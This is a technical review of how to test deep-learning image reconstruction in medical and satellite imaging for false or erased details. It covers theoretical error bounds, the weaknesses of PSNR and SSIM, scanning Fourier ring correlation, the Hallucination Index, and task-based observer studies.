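Accuracy on one image can also lead a method to draw false details in another. A network that returns (2, 8) whenever the sum is 10 is exactly right for a patient whose true image is (2, 8), so it must be wrong for a patient whose true image is (10, 0). Iagaru and colleagues prove this more generally for methods whose outputs are realistic and fit the data. Such a method draws a false detail in one object if and only if it is accurate enough on the same object with the detail present. A tester can therefore check for the problem without the true image of the misrepresented patient, by looking for cases where the method is more accurate than the data justify.

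A further theorem shows that small false details are inevitable for many methods. It assumes that all outputs are realistic. For any size below half the diameter of the feasible set, the method will hallucinate a detail of that size on some object in the set if either

- its outputs fit the data and are all nearly the same for a given scan, or
- its output barely changes when the noise changes.

A network that returns one image per scan automatically gives nearly the same output each time, so the theorem applies if that image is realistic and fits the data. Adding noise to training data, which developers sometimes do to make a network more stable, does not protect against false details either. A method can avoid the theorem by returning several different images, such as both (10, 0) and (0, 10), or a blurred image that nobody would mistake for a real one.

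The size of a false detail also has an upper limit. If the outputs are realistic and fit the data, it cannot exceed the diameter of the feasible set.

### Estimating the diameter

Nobody can list all realistic brains, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a collection of images. Their two algorithms together

1. run every image in the collection through the forward model,
2. keep, for a given scan, the images whose simulated measurements match the real ones to within the noise level, and
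3. calculate the distance between every two of these images and report the largest.

A person then looks at the two most different images and judges whether the difference matters. The tester can also measure the distance over only one region of the image.

The result is never larger than the true diameter for the given set of realistic objects, and it approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided every kind of realistic image has some chance of being included. If no image in the collection matches the scan, the method gives no answer. If only one matches, the method gives a diameter of zero, which may mean the collection is too small.

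An experiment with enlarged handwritten digits shows how such estimates can help and how they can mislead. The researchers trained three networks with different amounts of noise and inspected the first 100 test images from each. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations, and the other two produced more as the noise increased. The calculated kernel sizes follow the same pattern. They start at zero because no two digits in the training set had exactly the same small version. The calculation would probably also give zero for a finite collection of brain scans without noise, so a zero there would not be reassuring.

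When the collection contains no matching images, a tester can construct one. She takes a detail such as a cyst from another patient's scan, moves it to the chosen location and calculates how it differs from the current reconstruction there. She then adds only the null part of this difference to the reconstruction and blends the edges. In the two-pixel example, adding 4 to the right-hand pixel is the change (0, 4), and its null part is (−2, 2). Adding this null part to (2, 8) gives (0, 10), which still fits the measurement.

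If the modified scan looks realistic and shows a clear cyst, the measurements can't rule the cyst out. If removing the measured part leaves the cyst unrecognisable, the scanner would have recorded the cyst, so an output that fits the data can be trusted on whether it is there. The same procedure works for removing a detail, and it requires a known, linear forward model.

### Results for brain scans and satellite images

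For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 brain slices from the public fastMRI collection and simulated an eightfold acceleration. The automatic search failed because even the measurements of the two most closely matched slices differed by more than noise. The difference was enough for a U-Net to reconstruct details of one slice that were absent from the other.

Iagaru and colleagues then edited images by hand. In separate images, they added blood vessels, removed some, and added a cyst of the pineal gland, near the centre of the brain. All of these images looked realistic and closely fitted the original measurements, but none of the changes showed up in the U-Net's reconstructions. A patient with such a cyst could therefore receive an image that does not show it. The result was less clear for a larger mass. The scanner's measurements captured much of it, and its null part looked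 so different from the original that the researchers could not say whether the modified scan was realistic.

To get numbers, the researchers replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 slices and kept 1,686 pairs of original and altered slices. The U-Net's worst error in a pair was rarely as low as half the distance between the two images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the full distance, which is possible because two images are a very poor sample of all the brains that fit the data.

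The 314 rejected slices include some where the U-Net's two reconstructions differed too much relative to the size of the detail. In those cases the network may have been able to distinguish the ventricles, so the experiment can't show how often a ventricle would be lost. The measurements were also simulated from images that merged all coils and had no phase, a shortcut that can bias an evaluation.

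The satellite experiment used images from Sentinel-2, whose sharpest pixels cover 10 metres on the ground, and a generative network that enlarges the images so that each pixel covers 2.5 metres. There were only 179 pairs of large and small images, too few to expect whole scenes to match, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches and searched those for matches. The network's worst error was often close to half the estimated diameter, which suggests that its predictions were near the middle of the feasible set and less sharp as a result.

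Pasting details also showed that, in one scene, buildings in good and poor condition produced practically the same small image, so no method could tell them apart from that image alone. In another scene, the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, but the null part of the change only blurred them, so any method that fits the data has to show something like houses there.

Matching patches separately ignores their surroundings, so the patch diameters may overstate the ambiguity. For one patch, the search returned farmland in the middle of a forest as an alternative, which is possible but unlikely. A method that processes the whole scene could use the surroundings to rule out some alternatives.

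### What happens when the assumptions fail

A tester can check whether an output fits the data by running it through the forward model, as long as she knows how much mismatch to allow. In the MRI experiment, nobody knew the right noise level. Checking whether an output is realistic is harder. Iagaru and colleagues judged this by eye, and they write that there is no general guarantee of detecting unrealistic images.

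The two-pixel scanner shows why both conditions matter. The output (0, 20) doesn't fit the data, and it is 22.4 away from (10, 0). The output (−5, 15) fits the data but has an impossible negative pixel, and it is 21.2 away from (10, 0). Both distances exceed the diameter of 14.1. The lower bound depends less on these conditions.

| Problem | Worst error is at least half the diameter | False details are no larger than the diameter |
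|---|---|---|
| Output does not fit the data | Still true | May be false |
| Output is not realistic | Still true | May be false |
| Collection lacks a rare disease | Still true, but the real minimum may be higher | May be false |
| Collection includes impossible objects | Minimum may be too high | Still true, but too generous |
| Noise level is set too high | Minimum may be too high | Still true, but too generous |

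The noise level needs attention because the theory allows for the worst possible noise, including noise that looks exactly like a missing lesion. Suppose a scan has 100,000 measurements, each with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The noise vector then has a length of about 316. Under the theory, a lesion that changes the measurements by a vector of length 6 would count as almost invisible. But an ideal observer who knew what to look for could detect it almost every time, because random noise very rarely imitates the lesion. The bound is most convincing when the ambiguity remains with the noise set to zero, because more careful analysis of the same data can't remove that ambiguity.

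### Realistic appearance costs accuracy

The blurred satellite images and the crisp false lesion come from two ways of handling the same ambiguity. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that a method generally can't achieve both the lowest possible error and a perfectly realistic appearance. They call the error distortion, and define it as the average difference between an output and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs, as a group, resemble real images, regardless of the originals. One measure of it is how often the best possible judge could tell an output from a real image. At perfect quality, the judge is right half the time, the same as guessing.

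Suppose the only realistic two-pixel images are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and they are equally common. Always returning (5, 5) gives a squared error of 50, the lowest possible average, but that image is never realistic. Picking one of the two realistic images at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, for an average of 100. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest possible mean squared error. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels.

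There are also options in between. A formula from 2021, restated in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), gives the lowest possible mean squared error as

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²,

where P is the remaining distance from the real images, D* is the lowest error at any level of realism, and P* is the distance at which that lowest error occurs. The formula holds for P up to P*. In the example, D* is 50 and P* is about 7.1. Halving the distance raises the error only to 62.5. The outputs would be (7.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 7.5), halfway between the blurred image and the realistic ones. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) discusses how to choose such a compromise after training, without a separate network for each setting.

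One of the twenty liver patients with indistinguishable data has a lesion of 100 units. For a tester, that lesion matters more than the average error.

| Output | Mean squared error | Patient with the lesion | Nineteen patients without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the possibilities | 475 | Faint spot of 5 units | Faint spot of 5 units in each |
| Most likely possibility | 500 | Clean liver | Clean liver in each |
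| Random draw, lesion in 5% of outputs | 950 | 5% chance of showing the lesion | About one false lesion on average |

None of these outputs helps find the patient with the lesion. Always drawing a clean liver hardly lowers accuracy, and each image looks real on its own, but no image in the group shows a lesion. Blau and Michaeli saw a similar effect when they removed noise from a mix of handwritten digit images and blank ones. As the noise increased, the method that always chose the most likely image returned blanks more often.

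The trade-off exists for any measure of distortion, so a better similarity score can't remove it, though it may make it milder. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs fourfold, and no method combined very low distortion with very high realism on any of the six distortion measures they used. The most realistic methods had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, which is close to the doubling of squared error in the theory. Blau and Michaeli suggest that medical imaging may need low distortion, but the faint spots show that low distortion doesn't guarantee a usable image.

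Cohen and Kligvasser extend the argument from error to uncertainty, which they measure by the spread of errors for a given measurement. Their lower bound is the problem's inherent uncertainty multiplied by a factor that rises from 1 to 2 as the images become more realistic. This factor depends only on P/d, where P is the distance from real images and d is the number of dimensions. They conclude that the trade-off gets harsher in images with more dimensions. With P fixed at 10, the factor rises from 1.04 for 10 dimensions to 1.75 for 1,000, but keeping P fixed also requires far more realism per dimension. If P/d stayed constant, the factor would not change.

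The advice to consider putting safety before appearance is sensible for a scan that guides treatment. As *CHEM* points out, the result applies to a model as a whole, so a radiologist can't use it to decide which spot to distrust.

### Acting on a bound

If the measurements can't determine a feature in the specification, replacing the network won't help. One remedy is to measure more. Suppose the two-pixel scanner also records the left pixel to within 1 unit and gets 10. Combined with the sum, this leaves only the images from (9, 1) to (10, 0) as possibilities. The diameter falls from 14.1 to 1.4, and the smallest possible worst-case error from 7.1 to 0.7. In MRI, the extra measurements could come from a slower scan or another type of image in the same examination.

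Iagaru and colleagues also suggest curating the training data to make the problem less ambiguous. This helps if the removed images could never occur in practice. Removing images of rare diseases would also lower the calculated bound, but a patient with one of those diseases would still produce the same ambiguous data.

If nobody can measure more, the developer has to withdraw the claim. For the liver CT in the specification, a tester can paste the null part of a lesion 5 mm wide and 20 units darker than its surroundings into several scans. If radiologists accept the altered scans as real and see the lesion in them, the developer can't claim that the system will show or exclude such lesions at this dose and number of viewing angles. The tester can repeat this with larger and darker lesions until the altered scans no longer look real, and limit the claim to lesions of at least that size and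 contrast. Passing this check only means that the measurements contain evidence of the lesion, which the network may still erase.

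## Comparing restored images with reference images

A tester has to compare a network's outputs with reference images to find out whether it has kept the information recorded in the measurements. She can compare a few images by eye, but developers with thousands of images usually reduce each comparison to a fidelity score, and the errors they notice depend on which score they choose.

### What PSNR and SSIM average away

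The usual definitions appear in *fastMRI* (2018), which introduced the public collection of MRI scans of the same name. The first score is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(max² / MSE),

where max is the brightest value in the reference and MSE is the mean squared error, the average over all pixels of the squared difference between output and reference. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better.

Suppose a 512 × 512 image has a maximum brightness of 1,000, and a network's output is typically off by 10 units everywhere. The MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 40 dB. If the network also erases a 100-pixel lesion that is 100 units brighter than its surroundings, the MSE rises to 103.8 and the PSNR drops to 39.84 dB. A second network that erases the lesion but is off by only 9 units elsewhere has a PSNR of 40.7 dB, higher than the 40 dB of a network that kept the lesion. Erasing a lesion of the same size with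 a contrast of 20 units, as in the liver specification, would lower the PSNR by less than 0.01 dB.

SSIM compares small windows instead of single pixels. *fastMRI* uses windows of 7 × 7 pixels. At each position, the score is

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂)] / [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂)],

where m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and s₁₂ is their covariance. The terms with m compare brightness, and the terms with s compare contrast and pattern. Two constants, c₁ = (0.01 · max)² and c₂ = (0.03 · max)², keep the division stable in dark or flat areas. The score for an image is the average over all windows, and two identical images score 1.

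A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels touches 256 of the 256,036 windows in a 512 × 512 image. Even if the local score fell from 1 to 0 in all 256, the average would drop by only 0.001.

The constants can also hide the loss of a faint lesion, even in the window where it disappears. With a brightest value of 1,000, c₂ is 900. A noise-free window half covered by a lesion with a contrast of 20 units has a variance of about 100. If the output is flat in that window, the contrast part of the formula is 900/1,000, or 0.9. For a lesion with a contrast of 100 units, the same calculation gives 0.26.

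PSNR and SSIM aren't always highest for the same image. *fastMRI* applied total variation to knee scans with an eightfold acceleration. For images without fat suppression, PSNR was highest at a smoothing strength of 0.1 and SSIM at 0.01. Both scores can also be higher for a false image than for a correct but blurred one. *HalluGen* (2025) used industrial inspection photographs and brain tumour MRI to compare images containing false features drawn by a generative model with correct images that were slightly blurred. The false images scored higher on PSNR and SSIM, and also did better on LPIPS, a score that uses a trained network to imitate human perception.

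According to *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024), PSNR and SSIM usually don't match human readers' judgments of medical images, but most developers still rely on them because studies with several readers are slow and expensive. *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) reports that both scores level off early as reconstructions improve, and then fail to reflect structured errors that are still visible in a map of the differences.

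### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that judged images using both SSIM and radiologists. Teams reconstructed brain scans after the organisers had removed samples to imitate fourfold or eightfold acceleration. A third track used fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. The organisers used SSIM to select three finalists in each track. Six radiologists then looked at six cases per track, with the full scan as reference, and ranked the finalists by how well their images showed the disease.

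In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best average rank. This is limited support for SSIM because one team won all three tracks, so the agreement mostly concerns a single network that was clearly better than the rest. When scores were close, SSIM did not predict the radiologists' order. In the fourfold track, the second and third highest average SSIMs were 0.960 and 0.959, and the radiologists ranked those two finalists in the opposite order. The same happened in the eightfold track. Erasing the 10 × 10 lesion could lower SSIM by at most 0.001, the same as the gap between the two fourfold finalists.

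Another team's images had SSIM scores between 0.4 and 0.5 because the team's software had set the air around the head to almost zero, while the reference images had noise there. Muckley and colleagues estimated that this difference lowered the score by roughly 0.3, although noise in the air doesn't matter to doctors. The loss was about 300 times the largest possible penalty for the lesion. Excluding the background raised the team's score considerably, but not enough to make it a finalist. Testers who use SSIM should therefore mask the background and report how they did it.

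The radiologists also found false anatomy in images with high SSIM. One network drew a nonexistent blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples nearby. Another drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft next to a tumour-like mass, and a third added a false groove or vessel. Some networks made an abnormality look like normal brain. Several radiologists said none of the images in the eightfold track or the track with unfamiliar scanners would be acceptable in the clinic.

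All five finalist teams had trained their networks to raise SSIM or a multiscale version of it. Their images therefore scored very well on the measure used to select them, but still contained false vessels. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic, quantitative way to find such features at the time.

### How scanning Fourier ring correlation works

Kc and colleagues developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) for this purpose. The false features that people overlook are usually small and often show up mainly at certain levels of detail, so sFRC compares small patches, one level of detail at a time.

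A Fourier transform splits a patch into wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe edges, fine texture and most of the noise. The finest pattern that pixels can show has one light and one dark pixel per cycle, so for the CT images in the study, with pixels 0.48 mm wide, the limit is about 1.04 cycles per mm. Kc and colleagues expect broad shapes to match in almost any output, and the finest details to differ even between two good images. False features should therefore be easiest to recognise in between. (*CHEM* separates levels of detail with wavelets instead.)

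To check a set of outputs, the tester

1. cuts a patch from the output and the matching patch from the reference,
2. transforms both and groups their frequencies into rings, from coarse to fine,
3. calculates the correlation between the two patches for each ring,
4. finds the frequency at which the correlation drops to a chosen threshold, called the crossing,
5. flags the patch if its crossing is at or below a cut-off frequency, and
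6. moves on to the next patch until the whole image is covered.

The correlation for a ring is

FRC(ring) = Σ F₁ · F₂* / √(Σ |F₁|² · Σ |F₂|²),

where F₁ and F₂ are the frequency components of the two patches, the sums run over all components in the ring, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The comparison of half-maps in cryo-electron microscopy works in much the same way.

Suppose a ring has two components, with values 3 and 4 in the reference. If the output also has 3 and 4, the correlation is 1. If the network removed the second component, so the output has 3 and 0, the correlation is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. An output with 4 and −3 has a correlation of 0, although it contains as much detail as the reference.

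The cut-off comes from examples. The tester collects patches that experts or a theory have already identified as hallucinated, finds their crossings, and sets

cut-off = largest crossing among the confirmed examples + a very small number.

This rule catches every confirmed example, but the mildest one determines how strict the test is. Experts may also disagree on the examples. In *HalluGen*, two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

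Kc and colleagues used different settings for the two main tests.

| Setting | Enlarged CT | Threefold accelerated MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 64 × 64 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels |
| Correlation threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cut-off | 0.33 cycles per mm | 0.16 cycles per pixel |
| Source of confirmed examples | Five CT images, marked by hand | One MRI image, with a hallucination map |
| Images tested | 188 from one patient | Four |

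The CT cut-off of 0.33 cycles per mm corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 3 mm. A CT patch passes if it still matches the reference at that level of detail. The MRI cut-off corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 6 pixels.

For CT, the researchers consulted a medical officer and marked three kinds of error: plaque-like spots, indentations, and distorted small structures. With patches of 96 × 96 pixels or more, the method tended to miss these errors because the correct anatomy around them raised the correlation, while patches of 32 × 32 or less caused more false alarms. The rule gave a cut-off of 0.35, but the researchers lowered it to 0.33 because the method still caught all three kinds of error at that value, though not necessarily every example.

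For MRI, Kc and colleagues had no marked examples, so they tried combinations of settings and kept the one whose flagged patches overlapped best with a hallucination map. This makes the method's later agreement with such maps less impressive. The agreement is also incomplete. Kc and colleagues write that the two methods mostly agree and that each finds errors the other misses, although the FDA's catalogue entry for sFRC describes the overlap as full.

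### What the method flagged

The CT test used SRGAN, the network that drew the second loop of bowel, and a more advanced version called SR-WGAN. For comparison, the researchers enlarged the images with bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that calculates new pixels from their neighbours. The smooth and sharp images came from the same scan but were computed with different filters. The MRI test compared plain reconstructions, made without any prior, with those from a U-Net and from total variation.

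| Images | Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CT | Bicubic | 33.85 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| Smooth CT | SRGAN | 36.74 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| Smooth CT | SR-WGAN | 39.93 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
| Sharp CT | Bicubic | 32.86 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| Sharp CT | SRGAN | 33.72 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| Sharp CT | SR-WGAN | 36.05 | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| MRI | Plain, full scan | 30.54 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
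| MRI | Plain, half the samples | 29.23 | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| MRI | Plain, a third of the samples | 27.67 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| MRI | U-Net, a third of the samples | 28.18 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI | Total variation, a third of the samples | 28.13 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

SR-WGAN beat SRGAN by more than 3 dB on smooth images, yet sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches. In the MRI test, the U-Net's PSNR was only about 2.4 dB below that of the full scan, but the flagged share rose from 1.0% to 21.9%. SRGAN had learned from smooth images, and sFRC flagged 451 of its 12,032 patches on smooth test images and 787 on sharp ones. (Kc and colleagues describe SR-WGAN's training images as sharp in one place and smooth in others, so it is less clear which test images were familiar to that network.)

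Kc and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that sFRC agrees with the errors they found and that PSNR and SSIM don't. In the MRI test, PSNR ranks the five methods in almost the same order as sFRC. Only the U-Net and total variation change places, and they are practically tied on both measures. PSNR also drops on sharp images, by 3.0 dB for SRGAN and 3.9 dB for SR-WGAN.

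The rankings clearly disagree only on the order of the two networks, and on smooth images that disagreement depends on 51 of 12,032 patches. Neighbouring patches from one patient are not independent evidence, and Kc and colleagues say that false alarms might explain the increase.

sFRC's main advantage is that it shows where the errors are. A radiologist can inspect the 43 marked patches, whereas a PSNR of 28.18 dB doesn't show where to look. One marked patch in a U-Net output showed thickened grey matter and a missing groove, and another had lost a dark spot. The researchers also tried SSIM and a version of root-mean-square error on single patches, but could not find a pattern that separated hallucinated patches from correct ones. At least for the patches they tried, looking at small areas was not enough without also comparing them by frequency.

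### What a flag means

sFRC flagged more than a third of the patches from bicubic interpolation, even though that method has no training data and can't invent a loop of bowel. The flagged patches had lost fine detail. Counting lost detail is reasonable, because it matters as much as a false structure to someone who has to find a small lesion. But the flagged share measures how often an output fails to match the reference at a certain level of detail. Kc and colleagues call it a "hallucination rate", which suggests that every flagged patch contains something plausible and false.

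sFRC also flags ordinary artefacts. When the researchers simulated streaks, geometric distortion, blur and the noise of a scan at 5% of the dose, it flagged most patches in each image. They recommend whole-image scores for obvious errors, and warn that noise may also interfere with sFRC when a tester applies it to a denoiser.

The choice of settings can determine whether sFRC flags errors, so a developer could report a flawed image as error-free. In a third test, Kc and colleagues used PAIL, a recent reconstruction method, to compute a CT image from 36 viewing angles. With 64 × 64 pixel patches and the cut-off of 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. With 48 × 48 pixel patches and a cut-off of 0.50, it flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed bowel anomalies, false dark bands and missing boundaries between muscles.

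Kc and colleagues propose plotting the flagged share over a range of cut-offs to avoid depending on one. For fourfold CT enlargement, they suggest a range of 0.25 to 0.5. The lower end corresponds to the detail that survives in the small image. At 0.25, the method missed almost all the errors they had marked in their tuning images. If a developer must report a single number, a tester should ask for the cut-off to be fixed before anyone sees the test images.

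In the CT experiment, the five images used to set the cut-off came from the same patient as the test images. Both sets show the same organs, come from the same scanner and contain errors made by the same network. The method did find kinds of error that nobody had marked, such as fat turned as dark as air, which suggests that it learned more than the examples. But results from 188 slices of one patient don't show how well the cut-off works in other patients.

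In one CT image, sFRC missed several hallucinated patches that it flagged in images three and five slices further on. Kc and colleagues suggest that sFRC can miss an error that is spread over several patches and too small in each, or one that lies in an otherwise uniform area. In the MRI test, sFRC and the hallucination map both missed damage to a groove, and sFRC did not flag the loss of the fornices, two thin bundles of nerve fibres, in a total variation image. It also flagged a patch in an SR-WGAN image that appears to be a false alarm.

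Because of its denominator, the formula also fails to detect a uniform loss of contrast. Halving every frequency component of a patch leaves the correlation at 1. In a noise-free patch with a single lesion on a uniform background, a network could therefore show the lesion at half its true contrast and still score 1 in every ring. The texture of real tissue makes this exact case unlikely, but a tester who cares about faint lesions should measure their contrast as well.

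Medical officers reviewed flagged patches and found errors in the overwhelming majority. This is evidence that false alarms are uncommon, but measuring how many errors the method misses requires reviewing unflagged patches too. The smooth SRGAN test left 11,581 patches unflagged. If a radiologist checked 299 of these at random and found no errors, she could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged patches contain errors. The method could still have missed up to about 116 patches with errors, compared with the 451 it flagged. Kc and colleagues leave a larger study with several readers for future work.

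The FDA added the tool to its catalogue in September 2025. It is meant for companies that develop CT and MRI scanners or image software, particularly while they prepare a product for review. According to the entry, the right cut-off may differ between body parts and types of scan, so a developer can't simply copy 0.33 from the CT study. The tool also needs a matching reference for every image, so it only works on test sets, and radiologists can't use it to check the scan of a patient they are assessing.

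Within a test set, sFRC can still find errors that nobody thought to look for, because it checks every patch. Task-based evaluation covers only the features that a tester has chosen in advance, such as a 5 mm lesion. sFRC works best for finding possible errors for a radiologist to judge. A second full scan of the same patient is a useful control because it shows how many patches sFRC flags when nothing is wrong. A simple interpolation is also useful, to show how much of the flagged share could be lost detail.

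### Comparing distributions

Some networks, such as diffusion models, return a slightly different image each time. The Hallucination Index, proposed by Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, scores this variation. For one true image, the tester

1. simulates many noisy measurements,
2. reconstructs an image from each, which gives a distribution of reconstructions, p,
3. adds ordinary noise to the true image, which gives a second distribution, q, with the same apparent noise level and no false structure, and
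4. calculates the Hellinger distance between p and q.

The distance is

H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx).

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Estimating a distribution over all possible images is impractical, so Tivnan and colleagues approximate both with normal distributions.

The index was tested on simulated electron microscope images of brain cells, with 1,000 test images and 64 noise samples for each. The diffusion model used in the test removes noise in many small steps, and a user can stop it early. More steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the index. A developer who looked only at mean squared error would run every step and accept more false structure.

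The index works only if the second distribution, q, includes some noise. If a method is claimed to produce noise-free images, q shrinks to a single image and the index is always 1. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they tried only one family of diffusion models.

The index also has trouble with a small false feature that appears every time. Suppose p and q have the same independent noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and differ only in their average images. The formula then becomes

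H = √(1 − exp(−S / 8σ²)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the two averages. A false lesion and a slight blur across the whole image get the same index if they have the same S, just as they would get the same PSNR. In a 256 × 256 image, an average error of only a tenth of σ in each pixel already pushes the index to almost exactly 1. The index adds information mainly when the reconstructions vary in ways that ordinary noise does not, for example if a network draws different cells on each run.

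Kc and colleagues object that any measure of a whole image or distribution lets the correct parts outweigh a small error, and that nobody knows which value separates a faithful image from a hallucinated one. In their own tests, the Hellinger distance, which is supposed to be lower for better images, was better for the wrong images. It was 0.264 for the full MRI scan and 0.230 for the U-Net. In the smooth CT test, bicubic interpolation had the best value of the three methods.

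These results count against the distance as Kc and colleagues used it, but they are weaker evidence against the index itself. Kc and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the distance, and their networks return one image per input, while Tivnan and colleagues collected 64 reconstructions for each case. Noise may also have affected the results, because the full MRI scans contained added noise that the true images lacked. The original procedure would have added matching noise to the true images before comparing them.

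Xia and colleagues adapted the index to denoised PET scans. They propose measuring the noise in a uniform sphere about 3 cm wide, for example in the liver, and adding noise to the cleaner image until the noise levels match. They also recommend calculating the index for small regions, because one noise measurement can't represent a whole body. In their example, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than a conventional network, but it also produced more false content and had a higher index.

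Xia and colleagues admit that they can't say which value of their index would be clinically unacceptable, and that the noise in PET differs from the kind the index assumes. They suggest giving more weight to errors in important organs, since a false hot spot in the liver or lungs could affect a cancer diagnosis more than one in the bowel. Their definition of a hallucination leaves out erased lesions, so a tester who adopts their procedure also needs a separate check for those.

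## Measuring whether observers can still detect the signal

Task-based evaluation scores a network by how well an observer, either a person or a formula, can use its images to make a decision, such as a radiologist's decision about whether a liver scan contains a lesion. In the simplest version, a detection task, the observer gets a mix of images with and without the signal and classifies them one at a time. If the observer makes more mistakes after processing, the network has made the signal harder for that observer to find, however high the images' PSNR.

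### Detectability and the ROC curve

An observer turns each image into a number, called its response, which expresses how strongly the image suggests a lesion. For a radiologist, this could be a confidence score from 1 to 5. The observer reports a lesion if the response is above a threshold. Noise and normal anatomy make the responses vary, so some healthy images get higher responses than some images with a lesion. Detectability measures how far apart the two groups are:

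d′ = (mean response with the signal − mean response without it) / standard deviation of the response.

Suppose an observer's mean response is 10 points higher when there is a lesion, and the standard deviation is also 10, so d′ is 1. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the observer finds 69% of lesions and raises a false alarm on 31% of healthy images. A stricter threshold, at the mean for images with a lesion, lowers these figures to 50% and 16%. The observer is more cautious but just as able to tell the two kinds of image apart, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

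The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of lesions found against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a random image with the signal gets a higher response than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect observer 1. If the responses in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation,

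AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose a denoiser reduces the noise by 60% but the lesion's contrast by 70%.

| | Noisy image | Denoised image |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 10 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 4 |
| d′ | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Lesions found with 16% false alarms | 50% | 40% |

The denoised image looks cleaner, but the observer finds fewer lesions in it. The denoiser would have helped this observer only if it had kept a difference of more than 4.

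### Formulas as observers

The ideal observer's response is the likelihood ratio,

p(image, if the signal is present) / p(image, if it is absent).

The ideal observer uses the likelihood ratio to decide whether a signal is present. No other observer can have a higher AUC, and because of the data processing inequality, no denoiser can raise the ideal observer's AUC. Calculating the ratio requires the probability of every possible image, so researchers usually approximate it, for example with a trained network.

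The Hotelling observer is easier to calculate. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and it has the highest d′ of all observers that work this way. Its weights and detectability are

w = K⁻¹Δ and d′² = ΔᵀK⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the average difference between images with and without the signal, and K is the covariance matrix, which describes how the pixels vary together.

For example, in a two-pixel image, a lesion might add 10 to the left pixel and nothing to the right one. Both pixels vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8, because they show neighbouring tissue. A simpler observer, the non-prewhitening matched filter, weights the pixels by Δ, so it uses only the left pixel and has a d′ of 1. The Hotelling observer subtracts 0.8 times the right pixel from the left one. This cancels much of the shared variation and raises d′ to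 1.67, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.88. If a denoiser blanked the right pixel, the lesion would be unchanged and the matched filter would do as well as before, but the Hotelling observer's d′ would fall to 1 because it would lose the information it needs to cancel the shared variation.

Testers often use a channelised Hotelling observer to imitate people. It first reduces each image to a few numbers, each measuring the patterns in one band of spatial frequencies. It may also add random noise because people are inconsistent. It can process thousands of images, more than a radiologist would have time for.

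### Evidence from simulated scans

*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* compared five observers on simulated nuclear medicine images with random, lumpy backgrounds. Half of the 20,000 test images contained a faint blob. SSIM rose from 0.37 for the noisy images to 0.937 after denoising with a three-layer network, and to 0.954 with 13 layers. But all five observers were worse at detecting the blob in the denoised images than in the noisy ones. Adding layers further reduced the performance of the Hotelling observer and the approximate ideal observer, but hardly affected the matched filter. The deeper networks apparently damaged the relations between pixels more than the average contrast of the blob.

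In a separate test of purely linear networks, a Hotelling observer's AUC fell from 0.638 on noisy images to 0.616 after a 15-layer network processed them. The loss occurred in the last layer, which combines 32 internal images into one. The study reports such losses as the ratio of the two AUCs, here about 0.97, which makes the loss look small. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the observer's advantage over guessing fell from 0.138 to 0.116, or about 16%.

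Detectability fell most for small blobs and hardly at all for the largest. The study attributes this to training on mean squared error, which gives little weight to a signal of a few pixels.

In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) tested the same question on realistic simulated SPECT heart scans. SPECT, like PET, maps a radioactive tracer in the body, and heart muscle with a poor blood supply takes up less of the tracer. The researchers generated 4,800 virtual patients with varied anatomy and gave half of them one of four defects. They then simulated scans at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of that dose. For each defect and low dose, they trained a network on 200 pairs of images and tested it on 400 more pairs with a channelised Hotelling observer.

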